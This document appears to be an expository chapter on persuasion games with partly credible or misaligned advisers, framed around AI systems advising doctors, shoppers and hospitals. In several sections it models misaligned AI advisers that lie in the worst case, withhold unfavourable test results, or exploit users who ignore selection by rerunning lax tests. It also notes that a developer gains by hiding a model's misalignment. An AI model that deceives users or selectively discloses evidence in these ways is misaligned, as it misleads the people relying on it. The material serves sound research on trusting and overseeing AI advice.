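When χ = 1, the leader does best with a report that is "good" three times in four if the economy is good and one time in four if it is bad. The firm's posterior is 3/4 after "good" and 1/4 after "bad", so it makes a large investment half the time and a small one the other half. Average investment is 3/2, and the firm's expected profit is still 1/4.

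Now suppose χ falls to 2/3 and the leader commissions the same report. If the firm responded to "good" with a large investment, the leader would publish "good" whenever it could interfere. "Good" would then appear with probability 5/6 in a good economy and 1/2 in a bad one, so after seeing it the firm would assign a probability of only 5/8 to a good economy (own arithmetic). That is too low for a large investment, so the firm would make a small one whatever the bank published.

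The leader does better by commissioning a report that reveals the truth. The bank then publishes "good" in every good economy and, because of interference, in one bad economy out of three. The posterior probability of a good economy after "good" is 1 ÷ (1 + 1/3) = 3/4, just high enough for the firm to make a large investment. The firm hears "good" two times in three and invests nothing after "bad", so its average investment is 4/3. Each large investment earns the firm 1/2 on average, so its expected profit is 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3.

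When χ is below 2/3, even a fully truthful report can't raise the posterior to 3/4. Lipnowski and colleagues give a short proof in an earlier version of their paper. If "good" leads to a large investment, interference alone produces that message with probability 1 − χ in a bad economy, and no commissioned report can prevent this. The leader then can't do better than telling the firm nothing, and average investment drops to 1.

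| Credibility χ | What the commissioned report does | Average investment | Firm's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Says "good" in 3/4 of good economies and 1/4 of bad ones | 3/2 | 1/4 |
| 3/4 | Says "good" in 2/3 of good economies and in no bad ones | 3/2 | 1/4 |
| 0.7 | Uses three messages: high, medium and low | 1.4 | 0.30 |
| 2/3 | Reveals the truth | 4/3 | 1/3 |
| Below 2/3 | Tells the firm nothing | 1 | 1/4 |

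*Investment figures follow the formula in Lipnowski and colleagues. The report for χ = 3/4 and the profits for 3/4 and 0.7 are own arithmetic.*

When credibility χ is between 2/3 and 3/4, the firm's expected profit is 1 − χ (my calculation), so the firm gains as credibility falls, until the report collapses. A reform that raised the bank's independence from 2/3 to 1 would help the leader and hurt the firm.

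### Why the firm gains and the human in the running example doesn't

Lipnowski and colleagues call the firm's gain *productive mistrust*. It can occur when a fully credible adviser's bad news does not fully reveal the state of the economy. At χ = 1, the message "bad" leaves the firm's belief at 1/4, because the leader wants the firm to still make the small investment. Lower credibility makes "good" less convincing, so the leader has to make the bank announce "good" less often when the economy is bad. To keep the firm convinced at χ = 2/3, the bank must say plainly that the economy is bad whenever the commissioned report finds this. The firm gains because it then avoids small investments that would have lost money.

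The adviser in the running example has no more bad news to reveal, because its "decline" message already shows that the state is bad and its "act" message already gets the adviser what it most wants. As χ falls to 4/7, the announced rule becomes more honest, but the human receives the same information and her average payoff stays at 0.

This contrast underlies a general result. Lipnowski and colleagues call a plan "show or best" if every message either reveals the state or secures the adviser's favourite outcome. If there are only two possible states and a fully credible adviser's best plan is not always show or best, then, barring coincidences in the human's payoffs, there is some prior at which she does strictly better with a less credible adviser. They also find that, with more than two states, she can do better with an adviser that has no credibility than with one that has full credibility.

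The adviser never gains from lower credibility, at least in its best equilibrium. A more credible adviser can imitate a less credible one by announcing a rule under which it sometimes gives the advice the less credible one would give when not bound by its own rule.

### The capped value function

Combining the geometric methods for transparent and opaque advisers gives the adviser's best payoff at any χ strictly between 0 and 1. The adviser willingly sends the *top* messages when it is free to choose, and sends all others only when it follows the announced rule.

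The top messages must all give the adviser the same payoff, so on the graph of its payoff against the human's belief, it can combine them only along flat lines, as it would with a hidden rule. It can combine the other messages along sloping lines, because it must send them under the rule even when their payoff is lower. None of them can have a higher payoff than a top message, or the adviser would send it when free. Lipnowski and colleagues therefore cut the graph off at the height of the top messages, which gives the *capped value function*, and draw the concave envelope of that function.

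Let g be the human's average belief after top messages, b her average belief after the others, and k the share of the others. The adviser chooses these three quantities to maximize

k × (concave envelope of the capped graph at b) + (1 − k) × (quasiconcave envelope at g)

subject to two conditions. The first is Bayes plausibility, kb + (1 − k)g = prior. The second applies to each state separately:

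(1 − k) × g(state) ≥ (1 − χ) × prior(state)

When the adviser is free to depart from its rule, it sends only top messages, so in each state the probability of a top message must be at least 1 − χ, the probability that the adviser is free. In the running example, g is 0.5, b is 0 and k is 0.4, so the second condition for the bad state is 0.6 × 0.5 ≥ 0.7 × (1 − χ), which again gives χ ≥ 4/7.

The cap makes no difference in that calculation, because the top messages already reach the highest point of the graph. It matters in a variation from the earlier version of the paper, where the firm can also make a very large investment, worth 10 to the leader, but will only do so when certain that the economy is good. With full credibility, the leader reveals the truth and gets 5 on average. If χ is even slightly below 1, the firm can never be certain, because the leader would order the message for a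 very large investment whenever it could interfere. The cap then removes the peak of 10 from the graph, and the leader's payoff falls to 3/2, as in the original example (calculated here; the earlier version gives 3/4 on its own scale).

### When trust collapses

The adviser's payoff drops suddenly at χ = 4/7 in the running example and at χ = 2/3 in the central bank example. Lipnowski and colleagues prove that such drops are common. If knowing the true state would ever lead the human to anything other than the adviser's favourite outcome, then there is a prior and a level of credibility at which the slightest further loss of credibility substantially lowers the adviser's payoff. Otherwise, the adviser can get what it wants by telling the truth, so commitment is worth nothing to it.

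A collapse just below full credibility, as with the very large investment, is much rarer. It happens only when the adviser must rule some state out completely to get its favourite outcome. The human in the running example acts even when they give the bad state a probability of one half, so small lapses don't harm the adviser.

These results assume that the two sides settle on the equilibrium the adviser likes best, and an adviser known to break its rule may have trouble getting the human to play it. In the running example, if χ is 0.7 or less, the human can be right to ignore even an announced rule of complete honesty. This happens if she expects the adviser, when free to break the rule, to say "act" in the bad state and "decline" in the good one. The adviser loses nothing by doing this if she ignores it anyway. When χ is between 4/7 and 0.7, she may therefore act 60 percent of the time or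 never, depending on the equilibrium.

More credibility lets the adviser avoid this outcome. At χ = 0.9, it can announce that it will say "act" in 31 percent of bad cases. "Act" is then more likely to mean good than bad, whatever the human expects the adviser to say when it isn't bound by its rule. Her best choice is therefore to follow the advice, which guarantees that she acts about 57 percent of the time. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2024) prove a general version in *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion*. With finitely many states and actions, and for almost all payoffs the human might have, even the adviser's worst equilibrium payoff approaches its commitment payoff as χ approaches 1.

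One example of the exceptions involves a prosecutor who would rather see a defendant acquitted than executed, and a judge who considers life imprisonment and execution equally just punishments for the guilty. The prosecutor gains by investigating if the judge always chooses life imprisonment over execution, but does best to reveal nothing if the judge always chooses execution. Because the judge is indifferent between the two sentences at every belief about the defendant's guilt, slightly stronger evidence can't make the judge prefer one of them.

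### Credibility where the truth is unwelcome

An adviser's credibility may vary with the state. In the running example, only its credibility in the bad state matters, because in the good state the adviser recommends action whether it follows the announced rule or chooses freely. An adviser that always kept to its rule in bad states and never in good ones would still get its 60 percent.

In their earlier version, Lipnowski and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for an adviser that addresses a whole population, such as a seller who sends a product to reviewers. They also let this adviser buy credibility, at a cost that rises with the average level of credibility. The adviser buys complete protection against its own interference in the worst states and none in the others. When it can choose its credibility, a small rise in the cost never causes a large drop in its payoff. They take this to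 suggest that such collapses come from institutions that can't adapt.

If a developer could make its model reliably follow a published policy in only some situations, by this reasoning it would choose those where the honest answer loses a sale.

### An adviser whose target moves with the state

The adviser in all these examples wants the same thing in every state. Lipnowski and colleagues report that Min (2021) generalizes their model to advisers whose preferences depend on the state and shows that more credibility never lowers the adviser's payoff. In the setting of the savings example, Min finds that some credibility is strictly better than none for both sides.

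His proof uses the results of Blume, Board and Kawamura in *Noisy talk* (2007). They found that a small amount of random error in transmitting cheap talk can raise welfare for almost every size of bias. An adviser with partial credibility can introduce this error by announcing a rule that produces meaningless messages.

A more ordinary rule also helps both sides. With a bias of 0.1 and no credibility, the adviser's cut between "low" and "high" was at 0.3. Suppose it instead announces a cut at 0.5 and keeps to that rule half the time. "Low" now covers more of the higher shares, so the human invests 0.22 after hearing it, up from 0.15. The adviser wants her to invest more, so it becomes more willing to say "low", and when it doesn't keep to the rule it says "low" for shares up to 0.37. Her average loss falls from 0.031 to 0.024, and the adviser's falls from 0.041 to 0.034 (own arithmetic).

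In *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2021) tested the two-state, two-action version of the model in the laboratory. The running example uses the same version.

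## An adviser that may not share the human's goals

In the running example so far, the human has known that her adviser wants her to act. Now suppose she doesn't know what it wants. With probability α, the *alignment probability*, the adviser shares her goals and tells her the truth. Otherwise it is *misaligned* and says "act" in every state. She knows α but not which kind of adviser she has.

An aligned adviser says "act" only in the good state, and a misaligned one says it in both. Her posterior after "act" is therefore

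0.3 ÷ [0.3 + 0.7 × (1 − α)]

At α = 0.8 this is 0.68, so she follows the recommendation. She can believe "decline" completely, because only an aligned adviser says it.

Her posterior is the same when an adviser announces complete honesty and keeps to it with credibility α, so the threshold is again 4/7. But an adviser with partial credibility can eliminate her gain by announcing a less honest rule. A misaligned adviser cannot do this because it has no control over what the aligned ones say, so at α = 0.8 the human keeps an average gain of 0.16.

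### One adviser's success and the average over all advisers

In a group of 1,000 people facing this decision, 800 would have an aligned adviser and 200 a misaligned one. Of the 800, 240 would act, all of them rightly. All 200 of the others would act, 60 rightly and 140 wrongly. In total, 440 people would act, or 44 percent.

The misaligned adviser gets the human to act every time. If the human knew its motive, the adviser would succeed 60 percent of the time with its best public rule and never with a hidden one. So an opaque adviser with a bad motive, hidden among honest advisers, can influence a human more than a transparent one can.

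This doesn't contradict the result that secrecy can't raise an adviser's average payoff. That result assumes the human is right about her particular adviser, but here she is right about the pool of advisers and wrong about each one in it. Averaged over the pool, she acts 44 percent of the time, well below the limit of 60 percent, and her posteriors still average to the prior, since 0.44 × 0.68 + 0.56 × 0 ≈ 0.3.

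The average belief is 0.68 among people with a misaligned adviser and 0.20 among those with an aligned one. An honest "act" should raise the human's belief to 1, but dishonest advisers keep it at 0.68. The misaligned adviser gains its extra influence by making honest advisers less credible.

As α falls towards 4/7, a misaligned adviser still gets the human to act every time, the average rate of action rises to 60 percent, and the human's gain from the advice shrinks to 0. Below 4/7 she ignores every recommendation to act, so aligned advisers lose their influence too. They can't regain it by declaring themselves aligned, because a misaligned adviser would say the same.

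Whether a developer gains from secrecy therefore depends on what it already knows. A developer that cares only about how often users act prefers to hide its model's misalignment if it knows about it. If it has to choose before it learns what training will produce, then at α = 0.8 it expects users to act 44 percent of the time under secrecy, compared with 60 percent if it publishes the 3/7 rule and keeps to it.

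### When any kind of misbehaviour is possible

These figures depend on the assumption that the human knows what a misaligned adviser would say. *Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026) drops that assumption. In its model, the adviser receives some information about the state, summarised as the belief a Bayesian would hold after seeing it. The adviser's message is also a belief, such as "the chance that this patient is ill is 0.8". With a known probability α, the adviser reports its belief truthfully. Otherwise it can send any message. The human may also have private information, which is independent of the adviser's given the state.

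She chooses a strategy, meaning a response to every possible message, and judges it by

α × (average payoff if the adviser is truthful) + (1 − α) × (lowest average payoff that any misaligned behaviour could cause)

The second term treats a misaligned adviser as if it were trying to hurt her, though Dworczak and Smolin stress that she need not believe it is. She uses the worst case because she can't rule out any output from a misaligned system. Her uncertainty here comes from ignorance, but an adviser might also create such uncertainty on purpose.

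### The trust region

Every optimal strategy for the human is equivalent to one built on a *trust region*, a connected set of beliefs she is willing to accept. If the reported belief lies inside the region, she accepts it, combines it with her own information by Bayes' rule and takes the action that is then best. If it lies outside, she replaces it with the nearest belief on the region's edge and proceeds in the same way. The distance between a report and a belief on the edge is the payoff she would lose by acting on the edge belief if the report were true.

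The proof starts from the set of responses the human would give to at least one message. A misaligned adviser can trigger any response in this set by sending the right message, so the harm it can do depends only on which responses the set contains. How the human matches messages to responses matters only when the adviser is truthful, so she should answer each message with the response in the set that is best if the message is true. For some messages this is the ideal response, meaning she takes them at face value, and for the rest it is the closest one in the set.

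She still has to choose the size of the set. With a larger set, she can benefit more from a truthful adviser, but a misaligned adviser has more ways to do damage.

The paper's *minimax* result shows that the human doesn't need discipline to follow such a strategy, even though she has to discount a striking report when it arrives. If the adviser has finitely many possible beliefs and the human has finitely many possible private signals, the game between her and a hostile adviser has an equilibrium. In that equilibrium, her guaranteed payoff is as high as if she had known the hostile adviser's strategy in advance, and each of her responses is the best one given what she learns from the message.

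In that equilibrium, only aligned advisers send reports inside the trust region, because a misaligned adviser does more damage with an extreme report. Both kinds send extreme reports, in proportions such that a human who pulls such a report back to the edge of the region ends up with the belief Bayes' rule gives.

The result also connects the model to persuasion, because the human's guarantee is the same as if a hostile adviser had publicly committed to a reporting rule designed to hurt her. The only restriction is that the adviser must report the truth with probability at least α.

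### A doctor and an AI that reads x-rays

Dworczak and Smolin work through an example from medical triage. A doctor has interviewed a patient and must decide whether to order more tests. An AI system has analysed a preliminary result, such as an x-ray. The doctor and the AI each assign a probability to the patient being sick, and each probability is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. In the simplest version, the doctor scores 1 for testing a sick patient or not testing a healthy one, and 0 for a mistake. If she could see the AI's true probability, she would order tests whenever the two probabilities added up to at least 1.

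The AI is aligned with probability α. When α is 1/2 or less, she should ignore it. Above 1/2, the trust region is an interval centred on 0.5, with its lower edge at

[√((1 − α)(1 + 2α)) − (1 − α)] ÷ 2α

| Alignment probability α | Reports the doctor takes at face value |
|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | None |
| 0.6 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| 0.75 | 0.36 to 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 0.24 to 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 to 0.92 |
| 1 | All |

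*Own arithmetic from the formula in Dworczak and Smolin.*

Suppose α is 0.75, the AI reports a 0.95 chance of illness, and the doctor's own belief is 0.2. Taken at face value, the report would raise her belief to 0.83, and she would order tests. The trust region cuts the report to 0.64, which raises her belief only to 0.31, so she doesn't order them (own arithmetic). No report, however confident, can lead her to order tests unless her own belief is at least 0.36.

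If missing a sick patient is worse than testing a healthy one, the region shifts upwards, so she accepts higher reports than before and becomes more sceptical of reassuring ones. In general, the region shifts towards beliefs at which new information changes her decision least.

Dworczak and Smolin see a resemblance to how hospitals use imaging AI, mostly as a second reader or to decide which scans a radiologist should look at first. The resemblance is suggestive, but hospitals could be doing this for reasons unrelated to misalignment, such as liability or ordinary error rates.

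### How much alignment is enough

The threshold of 1/2 in the triage example holds whenever there are two states. In the simplest case, the adviser knows the state. If α is 1/2 and a misaligned adviser always reports the opposite of the truth, each report is equally likely in either state, so the human learns nothing from it. If α is below 1/2, a misaligned adviser can make the reports uninformative by lying only some of the time. If α is above 1/2, even lying every time isn't enough to cancel out the truthful reports.

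With more states, a misaligned adviser has to spread its lies over more of them. Suppose exactly one of ten laptops suits a customer, each is equally likely to be the one, and she gains 1 by picking it. A random choice earns her 0.1 on average. Following the adviser earns her at least α, even if every misaligned adviser names a wrong laptop, so the advice is worth having once α exceeds 0.1 (own arithmetic).

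Dworczak and Smolin prove that with N states the threshold lies between 1/N and 1/2, if information is always of some use to the human. The threshold depends on what the adviser knows, and it is 1/N if the adviser always learns the state. So a shopper might get some value from an assistant that is probably misaligned if she is choosing among many products and would otherwise be guessing.

### Two actions: follow all the advice or none

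Having many states doesn't help a human who, like the one in the running example, has only two actions and no private information. Dworczak and Smolin show that, outside a few borderline cases, she should either trust every report or trust none, and that she should never trust an adviser whose α is below 1/2.

To see why, let h be the probability that she acts after the most encouraging message and l the probability that she acts after the most discouraging one. An aligned adviser sends the encouraging message in the good state and the discouraging one in the bad state. The most harmful adviser does the reverse. Her worst-case average payoff is

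h × (α − 0.7) + l × (0.3 − α)

When α is above 0.7, she does best with h = 1 and l = 0, which means following the advice. When α is below 0.7, the best she can get is 0, by never acting. Acting on half of the recommendations doesn't help, because it only halves the gain or the loss.

In general, the threshold is max(G, L) / (G + L), where G is the average gain from acting in the cases where acting is right and L is the average loss from acting in the cases where it is wrong. In the running example, G is 0.3 and L is 0.7, so the threshold is 0.7.

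When the human knows that a misaligned adviser always says "act", she needs an α of only 4/7, or about 0.57. This is lower than the α she needs with the most harmful adviser, because "act" is good advice in the good state. If she follows an adviser that always says "act", she loses 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. The most harmful adviser says "decline" in the good state, so she loses the full 0.7.

| Alignment probability α | Payoff from following if misaligned advisers always say "act" | Payoff from following in the worst case |
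|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.23 | +0.20 |
| 0.8 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| 0.7 | +0.09 | 0 |
| 0.65 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| 4/7 | 0 | −0.13 |
| 0.5 | −0.05 | −0.20 |

*Own arithmetic. Declining every time pays 0.*

### What the worst case protects and what it throws away

The worst case is plausible when the adviser profits from the human's losses. A betting company's assistant, for example, would want customers to take bad bets and pass up good ones. If all misaligned advisers were like this and α were 0.65, someone who assumed they only wanted her to act would follow the advice and lose 0.05 per decision. Under the worst-case criterion, she would have declined.

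But under the criterion she makes the same choice even when misaligned advisers only want her to act, and she then gives up a gain of about 0.06. The gap between the thresholds is small when the proposal is unlikely to be good and grows as the prior approaches 0.5. The thresholds are 0.89 and 0.90 at a prior of 0.1, and 0.18 and 0.55 at a prior of 0.45.

The criterion can also lead the human to ignore warnings that are certainly true. Suppose the prior is 0.7, so that without advice she would act and gain 0.4 on average. If misaligned advisers always say "act", only an aligned one ever says "decline", and she should obey that message however small α is. At α = 0.6, obeying it would raise her average gain to 0.58. In the worst case, however, a misaligned adviser would say "decline" when the state is good, so under the criterion she should ignore the message unless α is at least 0.7.

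So the criterion suits a human who has no idea what goals a misaligned system would have. If she knows the direction of its bias, as she often will with a commercial assistant, she does better to use that knowledge.

Its protection also has limits. She is assumed to know exactly how likely misalignment is but nothing about how a misaligned adviser behaves. If she believes that α is 0.8 when it is 0.5, following the advice can lose her 0.20 per decision. An adviser also counts as aligned only if it reports the correct belief given its information, so a well-meaning but overconfident system counts as misaligned.

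### Which information to give the AI

The doctor in the triage example keeps her interview notes to herself. According to Dworczak and Smolin, she should do so in that model, because she can combine the notes with the AI's report on her own, and showing them to the AI could only help a misaligned one mislead her. In practice, withholding the notes may make the report less accurate, since an AI might read an x-ray better if it knew the patient's history.

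Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, ask instead which facts about patients a human should let an AI see when she doesn't know whether it is aligned. The payoffs match the running example, with treatment as the action. The human knows what share of patients need treatment. She picks an attribute that divides them into groups of known size, but she doesn't know how the attribute relates to need. The AI then reports the level of need in each group, and she treats every group whose reported level is at least one half. A misaligned AI can lie about the groups, but its figures must be consistent with the overall share she knows, or she would catch it.

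Suppose 30 percent of patients need treatment and the attribute marks 10 percent of them. By reporting high need in the marked group, the AI can get those patients treated. It can't do the same for the other 90 percent, because if half of them needed treatment, at least 45 percent of all patients would. So the human gains at most 0.1 from an aligned AI and loses at most 0.1 to a misaligned one. An attribute that marks 30 percent of patients raises both limits to 0.3. The human can limit the damage by revealing only attributes that mark small groups.

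If she weights the best case by α and the worst case by 1 − α, an attribute that marks a share q of patients is worth (2α − 1) × q to her, for q up to 0.3. She should therefore reveal the attribute that marks 30 percent if α is above 1/2, and nothing if it is below. (Fudenberg and Liang use the letter α for the weight on the worst case, so their formulas run the other way.)

This threshold of one half is lower than the 0.7 in the running example, although the payoffs and the prior are the same. It is lower because the check against the known share limits a misaligned AI to getting 30 patients in 100 treated, whereas a hostile adviser could otherwise get her to act wrongly in 70 cases out of 100. The greatest possible loss therefore equals the greatest possible gain. The best case, however, assumes that the attribute identifies exactly the right patients. If a real attribute predicted need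 only roughly, even an aligned AI would benefit her less, and the threshold would be too low.

The check works less well when the share who need treatment is between one third and two thirds. Suppose it is 40 percent, and the attribute splits patients into groups of 40 and 60 percent. A misaligned AI can report that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and that two thirds of the larger group do. These figures imply the correct overall share of 40 percent, so the human treats the larger group. If none of those patients needed treatment, she loses 0.6. If the attribute instead marks just under 20 percent of patients, this trick fails and she can lose at most 0.2. She should reveal this safer attribute when α is between 1/2 and 2/3, and the more informative one only above that (own arithmetic from their results).

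She can do better still if she can limit how much an attribute reveals about need. Fudenberg and Liang find that when no more than a third of patients need treatment and trust is at intermediate levels, she should choose inputs that can prove a patient needs treatment but can never prove that one doesn't. With 30 percent in need and α at 1/2, the best such input identifies 16 percent of all patients as certain to need treatment and leaves the rest with a 16 percent chance of needing it. A misaligned AI will pick patients to harm from the rest, but it can't tell which of them are healthy, so some of those it picks will benefit anyway. With such inputs, the AI is worth using at any α above 0.29 (own arithmetic from their formulas).

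In a revised version of *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) let the human also fix the share of patients treated in each group, while the AI chooses which patients to treat. A hospital can audit this share much more easily than individual decisions. The best limits on inputs are again lopsided, but they are reversed where treatment usually helps. The limits then allow an input to prove that a patient would be harmed but not that she would benefit.

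The revision also gives an order for handing over decisions. A cautious hospital should start with the groups for which treatment is closest to an even bet, and extend the AI's role to groups with more predictable outcomes only as the hospital becomes willing to accept a worse result from a misaligned system.

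## An adviser that can withhold unfavourable findings

A misaligned adviser does the most damage when nobody can check its reports. Suppose instead that an AI adviser supports each recommendation with an analysis that the human can rerun. It can't forge a result, but it can leave one out. Although she knows that its objective is always to get her to act, she doesn't know how many analyses it ran or what the omitted ones found.

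### Why silence can give an adviser away

An adviser gains nothing by withholding evidence if the human knows what evidence it has. Suppose the adviser in the running example holds a document that proves whether the state is good or bad, and the human knows this. In the good state, the adviser shows her the document. When it shows her nothing, she concludes that the state is bad and declines. She acts 30 percent of the time and gains 0.3 on average, as she would with a completely honest adviser, even though this one doesn't have to be honest.

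The same reasoning works with many grades of quality. Suppose a car dealer has an inspection report that grades each car from 1 to 5, and buyers pay more for any rise in the grade they expect. A dealer with a 5 shows the report. Buyers then know that a car without a report is a 4 at best, so a dealer with a 4 gains by showing the report too. This continues down the scale until only dealers with a 1 have no reason to show the report, so buyers can infer that a car without one is a 1. Economists call this *unravelling*. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) set out the argument, and Paul Milgrom did so in the same year.

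Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2026) point out in *Withholding Verifiable Information* that unravelling depends on buyers who respond to every small improvement in what they believe. Someone who can only act or decline won't respond to every such improvement. If she would act on both an excellent proposal and a mediocre one, an adviser with the excellent proposal gains nothing by proving that it is better.

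### True statements that stop short of the whole truth

An adviser might use this coarseness to get as much from true statements as a transparent adviser gets from a public rule. In *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, Titova and Zhang (2025) study an adviser that knows the state, is bound to no rule, and may make any true statement, however vague. They show that it can reach its commitment payoff only if some optimal public rule leads to one definite action in each state and never gives the adviser less than it would get by proving the state.

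The 3/7 rule in the running example violates the first condition. With two states, the only vague statement is "the state is either good or bad". The adviser can say this in either state, so the statement is no more persuasive than cheap talk. Only proof of the good state can persuade the human, so she acts 30 percent of the time.

With a finer description of the state, the prosecutor can again get 60 percent of defendants convicted. Titova (2022), in an earlier version of *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, returns to the prosecutor and the judge but lets guilt vary from 0 to 100 percent, with every level equally likely. The judge wants to convict defendants who are at least 70 percent guilty, so the prior chance that a conviction is right is still 0.3. The prosecutor states that the defendant is at least 40 percent guilty whenever that is true. The statement covers 60 percent of defendants,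 and half of them meet the judge's threshold, so the judge convicts them all. The prosecutor can't truthfully make the statement about a defendant who is less than 40 percent guilty.

Titova and Zhang prove that this always works when the human has two actions and the state varies continuously. With a finite list of states, the adviser falls short by no more than the probability of the state at the cutoff.

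With three actions, the second condition can fail. In an example from Shishkin and colleagues, a buyer can take nothing, a product, or a bundle of the product and an add-on. Quality is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. She buys the product alone if she expects quality of at least 1/2, and the bundle if she expects at least 3/4. The seller earns 1 from the bundle. If it earns 0.5 from the product alone, evidence works as well as commitment. If it earns 0.6, the best public rule would have it sell only the product at some quality levels above 3/4. But at those levels the seller could prove the quality and sell the bundle, so without commitment its average profit is 0.609 instead of 0.613, a loss of less than 1% (own arithmetic from their solutions).

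### The best result from a hidden number of tests

Titova and Zhang's adviser knows the state from the start. An AI adviser often has to investigate first, and the human may not know how thoroughly it did so. Arieli and Stewart (2026) model this situation in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*. The adviser can run a random number of tests, always at least one, and only the adviser learns the number. It designs the tests, sees the results and chooses which tests, if any, to show the human. She can verify the design and result of each test she sees, but she learns nothing about the others.

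Arieli and Stewart prove that her suspicion need not reduce the adviser's payoff. If the adviser's preferences are the same in every state, there is an equilibrium in which it still obtains its full commitment payoff. In this equilibrium, the adviser runs one kind of test as often as it can and shows her the most favourable result. It uses a stricter test than a transparent adviser would, to make up for this selection.

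In the running example, suppose that after each test the adviser has an even chance of being able to run another, so that it runs two on average. The test always comes out positive in the good state and gives a false positive with probability f in the bad one. The chance that the adviser gets no positive at all in the bad state is

½(1 − f) + ¼(1 − f)² + ⅛(1 − f)³ + … = (1 − f) ÷ (1 + f)

For the human to act 60 percent of the time, this must equal 4/7, as it does under the best public rule. That gives f = 3/11. The adviser then has a positive to show in every good case and in 3/7 of the bad ones, so the human's correct posterior after seeing one is 0.5, and she acts.

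If she took the same result at face value, as the outcome of a single test with a false positive rate of 3/11, her belief would rise to 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/11) = 11/18, or about 0.61. The more tests the adviser is likely to have run, the stronger the result must be at face value to leave her belief at 0.5.

| Average number of tests | False positive rate of each test | Belief if she takes a positive at face value | Correct belief |
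|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.86 | 0.50 |

*Own arithmetic, adapting an example in Arieli and Stewart. After each test, the adviser has the same chance of being able to run another.*

The adviser has no reason to depart from this plan, because the human acts only on a positive from the test she expects and declines if it shows her a laxer test or nothing. It would show her a positive in every case if it could, but in 4/7 of bad cases it doesn't have one. Randomness in the tests therefore makes it hold back in some bad cases, which Titova and Zhang's informed adviser could not be trusted to do. Titova and Zhang find the same effect when they let chance decide which true statements are available.

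A human who forgets that the adviser selects which findings to report puts the probability of a good case at 0.61 after a positive, when it should be 0.5. As long as the adviser keeps to the 3/11 test, this mistake doesn't change what she does, but she expects to gain 0.22 each time she acts and actually averages 0. An adviser that knows she forgets can switch to a test with a false positive rate of 3/7. A positive from that test, taken at face value, is just enough to make her act. By repeating the test, the adviser gets a positive in 60 percent of bad cases, so she acts 72 percent of the time and loses an average of 0.12 per decision. If it runs ten tests on average, she acts 92 percent of the time and loses 0.32 per decision.

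Discounting every result a little would not always correct the error, because a result taken at face value can move the human's belief in the wrong direction, as another of Arieli and Stewart's examples shows. Two states are equally likely, and the adviser wants the human to lean towards the true one without becoming too sure of it. It can run exactly three tests. It uses one to learn the state, hides that result from her, and runs the other two hoping for a useful result to show. In the first state, it looks for a result that occurs 42 percent of the time in that state and 58 percent in the other. On its own, this result would lower her belief in the first state from 0.5 to 0.42. But she knows the adviser looks for this result when the first state is true, so seeing it raises her belief to 0.67.

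The adviser's success in the running example also depends on always having at least one test. An adviser with no test has to stay silent, and she must decline after silence, since otherwise every adviser with bad results would stay silent too. She therefore turns down some good proposals. Arieli and Stewart's general condition implies that the adviser can't reach the full 60 percent if there is any chance it has no test. The loss is modest, though. If the adviser has no test 10 percent of the time, she can still act in up to 54 percent of cases.

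### When the adviser would rather prove the state

*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) reaches a less favourable result for the adviser. Its motivating example is drug companies, which must register some trials in advance but can run others after approval and keep quiet about them. The law requires companies to report these trials too, but the paper cites a finding that only 41 percent of 4,209 trials met a one-year reporting deadline.

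Their adviser begins with a public test, and the human sees its design and result. The adviser then learns how many more tests it can run in private, which may be none, and runs them one at a time. It can show her any of the results.

If the human knows exactly how many private tests the adviser can run, its ability to hide results does not change its payoff. An adviser that can run three more tests than it needs can use them on tests that reveal nothing, such as coin tosses, and show her all the results. She then knows that it has hidden nothing, and it gets its commitment payoff in every equilibrium.

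If she doesn't know the number, the outcome depends on whether the beliefs that the best public rule produces are *credible*. Dai and colleagues call a belief credible if, in every state it leaves possible, the adviser would do no better by proving that state to her. Their example has three actions, worth 0, 2 and 3 to the adviser, which could be buying nothing, a basic plan or a premium plan. The human buys the basic plan if her belief in the good state is at least 1/3 and the premium plan if it is at least 2/3. No belief strictly between 0 and 2/3 is credible, because in the good state the adviser could prove that state and sell her the premium plan.

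With a prior of 0.3, the best public rule leaves her belief at 1/3 in 90 percent of cases and at 0 in the rest, which earns the adviser 1.8 on average. Suppose there is an even chance that the adviser can also run one private test. Once her belief is at 1/3, an adviser that can run the test will use it to learn the state and show her the result only if it is good. Silence therefore lowers her belief from 1/3 to 1/5, and she buys nothing (own arithmetic).

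The adviser can partly repair this with a stricter public test that raises her belief to 4/9. If it has a spare test, it runs one that is always positive in the good state and positive 40 percent of the time in the bad state, and shows her the result only if it is positive. A positive result raises her belief to 2/3, and she buys the premium plan. If the adviser shows her nothing more, her belief falls back to 1/3 and she buys the basic plan. According to a formula in Dai and colleagues, no equilibrium gives the adviser a higher payoff than this strategy.

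| | How often she ends at 0 | At 1/3 | At 2/3 | At 1 | Adviser's payoff | Human's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best public rule, no hidden tests | 10% | 90% | – | – | 1.8 | 0 |
| Adviser's best equilibrium with a possible hidden test | 32.5% | 45% | 22.5% | – | 1.575 | 0.225 |
| Full truth | 70% | – | – | 30% | 0.9 | 0.9 |

*Own arithmetic. The human's payoffs are chosen to fit the cutoffs: the basic plan brings her +2 in the good state and −1 in the bad one, and the premium plan +3 and −3.*

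The human gains when the adviser can hide a test, because the adviser then has to be stricter in public to offset what it might hide. The firm in the central bank example gained from a somewhat unreliable bank in much the same way.

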